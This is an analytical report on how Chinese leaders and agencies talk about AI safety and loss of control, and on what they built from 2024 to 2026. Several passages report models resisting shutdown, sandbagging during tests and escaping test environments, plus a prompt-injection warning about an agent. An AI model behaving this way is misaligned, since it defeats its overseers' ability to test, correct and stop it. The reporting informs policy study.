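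*AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a July 2024 report with Xue as lead author, asked governments to pay for risk-assessment tools and other results of safety research, and to share them widely. The phrase reappeared later that year in a statement from Venice by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Yao helps convene. Xi's remark about AI as an "international public good" followed in April 2025, and AI Safety in China believed the Chinese government had never before described AI in such terms.

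Scott Singer concluded in the DigiChina forum that Xi's terminology was "directly borrowed" from international statements like the one in Venice. He took this as evidence that ideas from the global AI safety discussion could enter Chinese policy. The order of events is consistent with his conclusion, and Xue is an obvious person to have passed the phrase on. ChinaTalk's contributor also found it plausible that the scientists had influenced Xi's language, but pointed to two differences that Singer doesn't mention.

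The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, whereas Xi used the term for AI itself. His next sentence in Xinhua's readout was about helping Global South countries build up their technology. ChinaTalk's contributor therefore took him to mean that AI's benefits should spread worldwide, preferably through Chinese products and under rules that make them easy to adopt. On this interpretation, Xi may have been thinking of developers in Indonesia who can download DeepSeek's R1 and build on it.

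Chinese officials' later use of the phrase supports the contributor. In CGTN's *Analyst* (2025), a short item from China's state broadcaster two days after the session, a Beijing economist explained Xi's remark as a plan to narrow the digital divide. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released at a conference that July, opens by calling AI an international public good. According to Geopolitechs, Li Qiang told the conference that treating AI as a public good meant making it widely accessible, innovating together and governing it jointly. Joint governance leaves some room for safety, but Li listed it third. In July 2026 Xi listed the "international public goods relating to AI" that China had provided. His list included a UN resolution on capacity-building, an action plan on the same subject and a new cooperation organisation in Shanghai,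 but no safety research.

The other difference is that Xi said "international" (国际), while the scientists had said "global". Xinhua's English report used "global", as did CGTN and several of the DigiChina contributors, including Singer, so the match with the Venice statement looks closer in English than in Chinese. ChinaTalk's contributor was right to point this out, but also suggested that "international" hints at deals between particular countries, with good terms for China's friends. That is a lot to infer from one adjective. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Johanna Costigan quoted a plan by China's economic planning agency to contribute "global public scientific goods to the Global South". If the translation is faithful, officials can use "global" for the same kind of offer.

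Xi's staff may have found the phrase "public good" in Xue's report and used it for a different purpose, such as selling AI abroad rather than preventing an AI disaster. Singer would then be right about where the words came from, but they would not show that Xi shared the scientists' concerns.

### What shared wording can show about influence

A shared phrase is good evidence that experts influenced officials when the experts used it first, officials rarely used it for anything else, and both groups mean the same thing by it. "Early warning" is not good evidence because officials use it for every kind of disaster, and neither is "public good", because its meaning changed.

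A third phrase is better evidence of the scientists' influence. In 2021, Xue's expert committee called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's *Global AI Governance Initiative* echoed that call two years later, as Sheehan pointed out. Here the experts came first, and both texts addressed the same subject. Still, Xi had wanted AI to be "controllable" since 2018, and Xue's committee belongs to a ministry, part of the bureaucracy that supplies the leadership's drafts. The words could have reached Xi through that bureaucracy without anyone explaining to him why the committee had chosen them.

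Scientists also borrow from leaders. CnAISDA's founding text asks governments to ensure that AI is "safe, controllable, and reliable", which is Xi's 2018 formula with the last two words swapped. Experts who want leaders to listen have good reason to use their language, so the two groups' words would be somewhat similar even if the leaders had never listened.

Singer and colleagues used Xi's speech as evidence that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leaders. That is reasonable, but it would be circular to then use the group's influence as evidence that the speech was about catastrophic risk. Each claim needs some independent evidence, such as a draft, a memoir, or an account by someone who was present.

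The leaders may also have had their own reasons to talk more about risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in DigiChina's 2026 forum that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. As Chinese models approached the frontier, Lu thought, Beijing had more reason to address the problem, partly to be credible as a global leader. On this account, the leaders' circumstances changed much more after 2023 than the scientists' warnings did.

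In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed a test of CnAISDA's influence. They wrote that the World AI Conference the following month would give an early indication of how seriously top leaders engaged with the safety of advanced AI. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, which gave its experts a platform. Li Qiang said at the opening ceremony that humanity should always control AI, but Concordia AI, whose staff were in the audience, found his main messages very similar to those of his speech the year before.

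## Which risks the leaders meant: safety, security and control

Xi's contacts with scientists don't reveal which dangers he had in mind, so it helps to look at how Chinese officials use the words "safety" and "control" in their own work. Officials below the Politburo have been much more specific than Xi. They use 人工智能安全, "AI safety" or "AI security", for at least four aims:

- keeping what AI produces politically acceptable;
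- freeing Chinese AI from dependence on foreign technology;
- protecting the public from accidents and misuse;
- preventing loss of control.

The standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) less than two months after the plenum. TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content, faults in self-driving cars and the use of AI by criminals. It also complained that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software. The last risk on its list was AI that attempts "to seize control from humans". An official who asks for AI *anquan* (safety or security) could mean protection from any or all of these risks.

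### Four hard cases

Political control and public protection overlap when the subject is terrorism. China's national standard for generative AI counts "promoting terrorism and extremism" as a breach of "core socialist values". A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb complies with the standard, and most governments would want it to refuse. But Alex Colville of China Media Project found sample test questions in which academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. One body helped to write both the questions and the standard. Knowing that a Chinese company tests its model for terrorist content is therefore not enough to tell whether the company is trying to prevent attacks or to censor research and art.

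On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that the most capable American models might seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. His warning is about misuse. Even if nobody in China used these models and China replaced its foreign chips and software, an attacker abroad could still use the models to look for flaws in Chinese-made systems.

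In March 2025 three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators then slowed their approvals of self-driving technology. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives this as an example of growing official caution. The crash was a matter of public safety, but TC260's 2024 text also uses "loss of control" for ordinary failures, such as when misuse or an outside attack disrupts AI in traffic or medicine. The phrase therefore does not always refer to humanity losing control of AI.

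Escapes from test environments are the hardest to classify. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the testers could still switch it off, this was not loss of control in the sense used here, but a system that people couldn't stop might begin by doing something similar.

Measures that serve one of these aims often do nothing for the others, so it matters which one an official has in mind. Blocking questions about Taiwan doesn't protect China against a chip embargo, and switching to Chinese chips wouldn't make a model less likely to deceive its testers.

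### What Chinese developers have to test for

In March 2025 the CAC, the internet regulator, released the final version of the generative AI standard, which TC260 had been preparing since at least February 2024. Developers must compile a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content and language their service offers, and update it at least monthly. They must guard against 31 main risks. Foreign testers would recognise some of these, but the list begins with violations of core socialist values, such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Companies must register a model with the CAC and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China.

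In July 2025, Colville used the standard to challenge the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, which Scott Singer had taken as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville pointed out that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the standard, which was well under way when they signed the pledge. Colville therefore thought the standard, which puts political security first, was probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "safety".

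Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and gave stock replies about the government's efforts on behalf of ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but added praise for the government's work.

This is strong evidence about what Chinese companies have to do, but weaker evidence about what they or the leaders fear. Colville assumes that *anquan* means the same in a company pledge as in a standard for chatbots, although TC260 used it for four different things in a single document. The chatbots' answers show that content controls work, which the analysts Colville criticised didn't deny. Three months later, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding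 AI regulations and thought this unlikely to change. Analysts still disagree about whether Chinese officials have added other dangers to their idea of AI safety.

AI Safety in China reported that the first draft of the standard left out the long-term risks in TC260's February 2024 guidance, and that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards kept the drafts' focus on current harms. Singer wrote in the New York Times that California requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control or kills large numbers of people, whereas China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

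Officials have relaxed even political requirements that threatened to slow the industry. Their first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI required all training data to comply with information controls and reflect core socialist values. Meeting that requirement would have set developers back by months. The final rules covered only output that the general public could see.

Colville noted that some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. Under that definition, which is broader than the one used here, part of Chinese AI safety policy would be a cause of catastrophic risk.

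### The safety framework in three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is a better source on other dangers, because it covers more than chatbots and the committee has revised it every September. In the 2024 version, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training sets and to trace how customers use their systems.

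TC260 gave less practical guidance on loss of control. It described a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. It listed this under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It proposed two technical measures for ethical risks, one of which deals with discrimination. The other calls for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. These controls might help if a system misbehaved, but they were evidently not designed for an AI takeover.

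TC260 said more about both subjects in 2025. Sheehan and Singer thought its discussion of weapons might be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI systems inevitably gain some dangerous knowledge in training. TC260 feared that terrorists could get at this knowledge through systems that look up documents as they answer. It called this danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", so "loss of control" does not always refer to AI systems escaping their operators' control.

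In the new version, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in machine intelligence, and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a governing principle. It also proposed countermeasures, including circuit breakers, "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a system to ensure that people make the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. According to The Straits Times, an expert wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

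TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited industry reports that some of this had already happened. In those reports, models had disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, hidden their abilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broken out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 listed such behaviour under model safety, alongside false answers and weak safeguards, rather than treating it as a distant ethical question. It also wrote that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch for whether its development would outrun human foresight and control. Zheng Nanning had made both points at the World AI Conference in 2025.

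In the 2024 version, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it had added threats to human survival and development, and it called for work on shared rules for handling "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). China's technical officials therefore use *anquan* to cover catastrophic risk in the sense used here, and they became more specific about it each year.

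The frameworks are much weaker evidence of priorities. The 2025 version covers nearly thirty risks, and a committee can easily add another. In 2026 TC260 still called innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务) and complained about countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software. None of the versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding off on new binding law.

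The frameworks could also be diplomacy, since TC260 publishes them in English as well as Chinese and linked the first to China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that the 2025 version was mainly for Chinese readers, because TC260 had released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and the earlier version had already led to Chinese technical standards. TC260 released the 2026 version at the opening of the same annual event, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) records, so its release shortly before talks between China and the United States needs no diplomatic explanation.

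### A "medium-low" priority

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry, did rank the risks in a 58-page report on AI safety published in November 2025. It proposed setting priorities by how severe and likely a harm was and how mature the technology was. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that CAICT gave top priority to severe harms that were likely and already visible in current systems, and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. CAICT rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low" because it judged this very severe but unlikely in the near term.

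The ranking supports the development-first reading less strongly than it seems to. CAICT accepted that loss of control would be extremely serious and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It ranked the risk low based on a forecast of how likely it was, and under its own method the priority should rise as the likelihood does. Ten months later, TC260 published a list of models that had resisted shutdown or broken out of tests, which is the kind of evidence that could raise the ranking.

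CAICT also found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This finding from a state-affiliated think tank confirmed the factual part of Colville's argument.

The report doesn't mention risks from AI-assisted weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. Three days after the report's release, the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the combined risks of AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters did not mention dangers from AI. AI Safety in China suggested that the government may have singled out chemicals because it had just co-hosted a workshop on them. Evidently, a risk left out of one official document may still worry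 other parts of the state.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

The leaders' own vocabulary of control has a longer history than either of the disputed statements.

| Date | Occasion | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | "Controllable" (可控) | AI |
| October 2023 | *Global AI Governance Initiative* | "Always under human control" | AI |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "Controllable", used twice | AI; hardware and software |
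| 30 January 2026 | Politburo study session | "Technology out of control" (技术失控) | Future industries |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | "Always under human control"; "loss of control" (失控) | AI |

"Controllable" is the vaguest of these terms because it leaves open who is in control. In the 2025 readout, Xi used it to describe both a supply of chips and software that foreigners can't cut off and AI that is *anquan* and reliable. *AI Safety in China* took an essay on national security from the same year as a sign of concern about loss of control because it repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", but an official worried about American chips could just as well use that slogan.

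"Always under human control" at least specifies that humans are in control. The phrase predates both disputed statements, so the plenum's drafters could have used it in 2024 and Xi could have used it in 2025, but as far as the published texts show, neither did. Anyone who thinks the leaders' language grew steadily more alarmed has to explain why Xi went back to the weaker word in 2025.

Even human control can mean more than one thing. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's 2026 forum, Rebecca Arcesati discussed an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before Xi's July speech. She wrote that, taken at face value, the essay suggested the Party was leaning towards a broad definition, in which people keep their own judgement and power. A hospital that let software make every diagnosis might not meet that definition, even if it could turn the software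 off at any time.

### Two speeches in January 2026

Before July, some press reports had already said that Xi had warned about losing control of AI. The New York Times reported that in late January he had told officials from across the country that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". Arcesati wrote that Xi had given a warning at a Politburo study session that month, but about future technologies in general. The accounts probably differ because they describe separate meetings.

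On 20 January Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the South China Morning Post, dates his description of AI as "epoch-making" to that meeting. The New York Times quoted the same word alongside the warning, so it was probably reporting on the same speech. Its source may have been a 24 January Xinhua item, mentioned by Trivium China, about the Party School discussion of balancing AI development and security risks.

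The Party journal *Qiushi* published a text of the speech at the end of April. It includes a warning against rushing headlong into new industries, which Tom's Hardware had also quoted, but it does not contain the word "epoch-making" or mention loss of control. In this text, Xi says only that AI promotes development in many areas and also brings "some potential hidden dangers" (一些潜在隐患). That is milder than "unprecedented risks and challenges" and close to his language of 2018. Either the editors cut the stronger passage, or state media took it from other remarks at the meeting.

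The Politburo session on 30 January was about the industries of the future. According to the full Chinese text, Xi asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with "new types of risk", namely technology out of control, ethical failures and the abuse of data. *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), an English translation, lists the industries as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, AI in robots and other machines, and sixth-generation mobile networks. Arcesati was therefore right about this session. The session also supports the view that Xi's three systems are general emergency planning, since he applied them here to fusion and mobile networks as well as to AI.

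The New York Times can't have taken its quotation from the official account of that session. Xinhua's readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), says only that China should "guard against related risks", and *Qiushi* did not print the full speech until months later. The July speech is the first published text in which Xi applied the term to AI, though he may well have warned on 20 January that AI could spiral out of control.

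### How specialists read the July speech

Xi mentioned control twice in his speech at the World AI Conference. In the second of his four main points, he said that countries should guard against misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He used the phrase "loss of control" only near the end, when he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against such a loss (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

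Xi did not define the term, and Chinese officials apply 失控 to very different events. TC260 used it in 2026 for a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line. In May of that year, the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of AI agents, next to data poisoning and software flaws. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that mostly covered near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some measures to limit autonomy. Xi could have meant any of these, or the machine that seizes power in TC260's first framework. His rhetorical question about how humans should live with machines that begin to think suggests he meant something larger than a warehouse accident, but it is hardly a warning of catastrophe.

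Arcesati found the reference to loss of control "new and more interesting" than the familiar talk of controllable AI. But neither the speech nor other policy signals made it clear to her that the leaders worried about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She thought Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) might be a clue that they did, because inherent risks could include flaws in the design of models.

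TC260's frameworks make this clue less useful. The committee classifies models that deceive their testers as an inherent risk, but it puts biased algorithms, leaked data and foreign chip embargoes in the same category. Its secondary risks range from effects on the environment and social structure to AI that escapes human control. If Xi's drafters took the two terms from TC260, the terms cover nearly every AI risk, from minor to catastrophic.

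Xiaomeng Lu paid more attention to how prominently Xi discussed risk. Leaders had usually left safety to the end of their remarks on AI or mentioned it in passing with other governance topics. This time Xi made it one of his main points, and he had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", and left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. China's leaders might now think more capable models endanger China itself. They might also want to please foreign audiences, such as the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI.

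Leaders with either motive could have given the same speech. The science conference is slightly better evidence of a real change, because Xi was speaking there to a mainly domestic audience. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept "always under human control" in its English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), but left out the sentence on loss of control. The omission fits poorly with the idea that Xi named loss of control to impress foreigners. It may also mean that the ministry did not consider the sentence important.

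Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China concluded that Beijing was now paying substantially more attention to AI regulation and ethics. She expected more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish, although Xi had repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Arcesati thought analysts should next watch whether these signals led to more technical safety research or to tighter official control of the industry. Lu noted that for now China placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

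In September, TC260 copied Xi's sentence about always keeping AI under human control, word for word, into its principle on "preventing loss of control", which it had adopted ten months before he spoke. His drafters may have learned the term from the CAC's experts, or both may have used an ordinary Chinese word. Either way, China's standards officials now treat Xi's sentence as being about loss of control. In the same passage, they cited out-of-control AI agents as an example of a prominent risk.

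### Reading the earlier texts in the light of 2026

The July speech removes one argument for the development-first reading, that Xi avoids the subject of loss of control and only scientists and standards committees raise it. A reader might go further and conclude that Xi already had loss of control in mind in April 2025, when he called AI's risks "unprecedented", or that the Central Committee did in July 2024, when it promised an oversight system.

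That inference is weak because much changed between 2025 and July 2026. Chinese models came close to the frontier, which Lu thinks made their safety more urgent for Beijing. AI agents became common enough to be the theme of the 2026 conference, where Sixth Tone reported that concern was moving beyond harmful content to systems that plan and act on their own. TC260 had also made preventing loss of control a formal principle. Even a leader who had never considered the danger in 2025 would therefore have had several new reasons to mention it by July 2026.

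Xi's July 2026 speech adds little evidence about whether he had loss of control in mind in April 2025. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks it 30% likely that he did, and that the chance of his naming it by July 2026 was 80% if he did and still 60% if he didn't, because of events in between. Hearing the speech should then raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 36%. The speech is much better evidence of what Xi thought in July 2026.

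The January study session is more helpful for interpreting the April 2025 readout because *Qiushi* later printed Xi's speech, which shows what Xinhua had left out. In the speech, Xi named three dangers, including technology out of control, and asked for three emergency systems. Xinhua reduced all of this to "guard against related risks". It could have shortened the 2025 speech in the same way, so the absence of loss of control from that readout is only weak evidence that Xi didn't mention it, and no evidence that he did.

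Xi's remarks are an even less direct guide to the plenum clause, which a drafting group wrote and the whole Central Committee adopted two years before he spoke. TC260's first framework is closer in time, and TC260 works under the CAC, which would have to carry out much of the oversight. The framework shows that by September 2024 these officials already understood AI *anquan* broadly, to include machines seizing control as well as ideology, chip embargoes and car crashes. But TC260 presented the framework as a way to implement the 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative*, and did not mention the plenum in the introduction.

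## What China built after the two statements

Both camps agreed that China's later actions would be better evidence than its officials' choice of words. To use that evidence fairly, analysts need to specify what they would expect China to do under each reading before they look at what it did.

Supporters of the concern reading made fairly clear predictions. Sheehan looked for compulsory tests for specific dangers and for a state body like the British and American AI safety institutes. The Economist thought the plenum clause might lead to new restrictions on research. Singer expected regulation soon after the 2025 study session. Together, these forecasts describe binding duties aimed at catastrophic risk, with a regulator able to test a model or stop its release.

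Analysts who favored the development-first reading made fewer explicit forecasts, though Trivium China predicted a wave of state support for AI. The reading implies that officials would repeat the safety language, regulate familiar harms, leave other safety measures voluntary, and put off anything likely to slow the industry. Almost any modest measure fits this description, so testing the reading requires specifying what would count against it. A requirement to check whether models help people make biological weapons would be strong evidence against it, as would an order from regulators to hold back a finished model.

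We also learn little about the two statements from a measure that would have been introduced without them. For example, TC260 was already working on the 2025 standard for generative AI before the plenum.

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA's English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, lists development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association".

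CnAISDA is more accurately called a network, because it links organisations that already existed, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Another member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for development among the safety specialists.

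Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, who wrote that study, assessed the association again in AI Frontiers in October 2025. The association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, which a body meant to supervise Chinese companies would be expected to have. They called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and found that it had taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale. In their view, China still put growth ahead of the safety of the most advanced models, both in domestic policy and in diplomacy.

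Canada and France built their institutes as similar networks, so the structure alone is not a sign of indifference. It also spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. The plenum's drafters had avoided the same choice when they named no agency to run AI oversight. The more important difference from the British institute is that CnAISDA does not test models.

Some of its members do. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe AI risks, written with Concordia AI. It sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as biological weapons, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then checked 18 models against them, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The framework is serious work on catastrophic risk, but developers are free to ignore it. The idea behind it, that safety should improve in proportion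 to capability, also predates the plenum. The laboratory's director presented it shortly beforehand, at the July 2024 World AI Conference.

CnAISDA's origins predate both statements. Singer and colleagues say that a group of well-connected experts began designing a Chinese counterpart after Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The plenum clause may have helped them win official support, although nobody has shown that it did. The study session cannot have helped, because the association was already ten weeks old by then. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, first publicly confirmed that the government had supported the association's creation.

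Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that the leadership was focused on the risks of advanced models. As of October 2025, China did not have the kind of institute that many observers had expected from the plenum.

### Emergency planning

Officials moved faster on emergencies. The plenum may have influenced the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, but Xi's remarks at the study session could not have, because they came later.

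A national emergency plan is mainly an instruction to officials, not to companies that train models. It could still help in an AI catastrophe, since someone would have to coordinate the response whatever the cause. But planners can prepare for AI accidents without believing that AI threatens humanity.

In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published emergency response guidelines for companies that provide AI services. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises them. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs and outputs with automatic alerts. They should also be ready to suspend the service or retrain the model if something goes wrong, and they should report significant incidents to regulators. TC260 grades incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the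 harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is in the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below.

Of all the measures since April 2025, these guidelines seem the most likely to have come from the study session. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and five months later TC260 told companies how to do all three. Concordia AI also saw the connection, but it found that the guidelines closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so TC260 might have written something similar without the speech.

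The guidelines cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks on AI systems. They briefly mention models that share hacking techniques, but not biological weapons or loss of control. A company whose model copied itself to an outside server would find no obvious category for the event. Concordia AI argues that the same teams and reporting channels could later deal with more extreme risks. That is true, and it would be easier than starting from nothing, but it is not evidence that officials have decided to use them that way.

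In March 2026, Chinese agencies responded quickly and publicly to dangers that were already apparent in OpenClaw, an AI agent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued guidance on OpenClaw titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which became a popular topic on social media.

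In November 2026 the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law along with 14 others. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not connect the amendment with AI, so this report does not count it among the results.

### The missing AI law

A national AI law could give the plenum clause legal force. The State Council said in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans that it was preparing a draft, but in its 2025 plan it promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". AI Safety in China reported that the legislature's plan was equally vague and repeated the previous year's wording. (The Economist had written in August 2024 that the law was missing from that year's agenda, probably referring to the legislature's plan.) In the first year after the plenum, the law seemed to be getting further away.

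Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, answered in the People's Daily and Legal Daily that the approach was evolving, not stalling. She argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI requires changes across the whole legal system. Lawmakers could add provisions on AI to laws they were already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law. Regulators could issue "small, fast, and targeted" rules in the meantime, and a comprehensive law could come later.

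Zhang had a reason to be optimistic, since she led the drafting of one of the scholars' proposals for an AI law, but her account has held up fairly well. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. In August 2026 lawmakers took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, and the draft has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). AI Safety in China reported that regulators finished rules on AI companions in spring 2026, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. These rules are binding, and they show that Chinese regulators will still impose duties on AI companies when a harm worries them enough.

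None of these measures deals with catastrophic risk. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, to improve ethics guidelines, and to strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety oversight. "Oversight" recalls the plenum clause and "risk monitoring" recalls Xi's speech, so either could have prompted the wording. The article puts the Party's promise into law, but it appears in the chapter on support and promotion, and Concordia AI concluded that it gives developers no new legal duties.

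A government white paper on national security, published on 12 May 2025, 17 days after the study session, shows the same pattern. It called for AI safety oversight and evaluation systems and for faster legislation. Officials were evidently repeating the language of the plenum clause, and they named no specific AI danger. The session probably had little effect on the timing, since a white paper takes longer than 17 days to prepare.

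### The Five-Year Plan and the revived law

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, sets national priorities to 2030. Its practical effect on AI safety depends on the agencies that carry it out. One of them, the NDRC, described its plans at a news conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI's whole life cycle, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) covered the same news conference and led with the use of AI to create new sources of growth.

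The promise about the whole life cycle could be important. Most of China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public, and they exempt research and the open release of models. A dangerous model could do harm before the public used it, for example if thieves copied it from a laboratory. Standards that began with training might close this gap. However, the generative AI standards already require checks at several stages of a model's life without covering catastrophic risks, so we can't tell from the promise alone whether the new standards would cover them.

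Officials had been preparing for a law throughout 2026. In March the justice minister promised to speed up research on AI legislation. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that this research was accelerating. These statements support Zhang's view that China had not abandoned the law. But as Caixin noted in November, China still had no national law devoted to AI. Three days after the news conference, the legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities and other subjects, but none on AI.

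Legal scholars have drafted two versions of an AI law. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, and the other proposes closer governance of advanced systems. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that neither has legal effect. The lead drafters of both also wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. They acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and recommended more caution with the most advanced ones. This gives the concern reading some support, because people with these views may help write the law. However, Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many of the scholars' debates seemed to have little effect on policy.

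On 6 November 2026, the legislature ratified the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a little over 15 months after Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025. Its announced aims are to cooperate on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. The State Council had been planning an AI law since 2023. The part of Xi's 2025 speech on international cooperation led to a ratified agreement faster than the part on risk led to a law, though the comparison is not entirely fair because a treaty is probably easier to complete than a law that divides ministries and affects thousands of companies.

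### Testing and releasing the most capable models

Ng had pointed out that regulators could add catastrophic risks to the assessments companies already have to make. In 2026, regulators took several steps that came close to this.

In May, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines urging developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These measures would be useful against a system that resisted correction. The guidelines came about two months after the OpenClaw warnings, so the sudden popularity of agents explains them at least as well as anything Xi said in 2025. The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China had not proposed placing independent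 monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic had advocated.

State bodies were also developing tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for large models. It addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), though the invitation did not make the assessments a condition of release. By September the regulator had flagged two more serious dangers, loss of control and the combination of AI with biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

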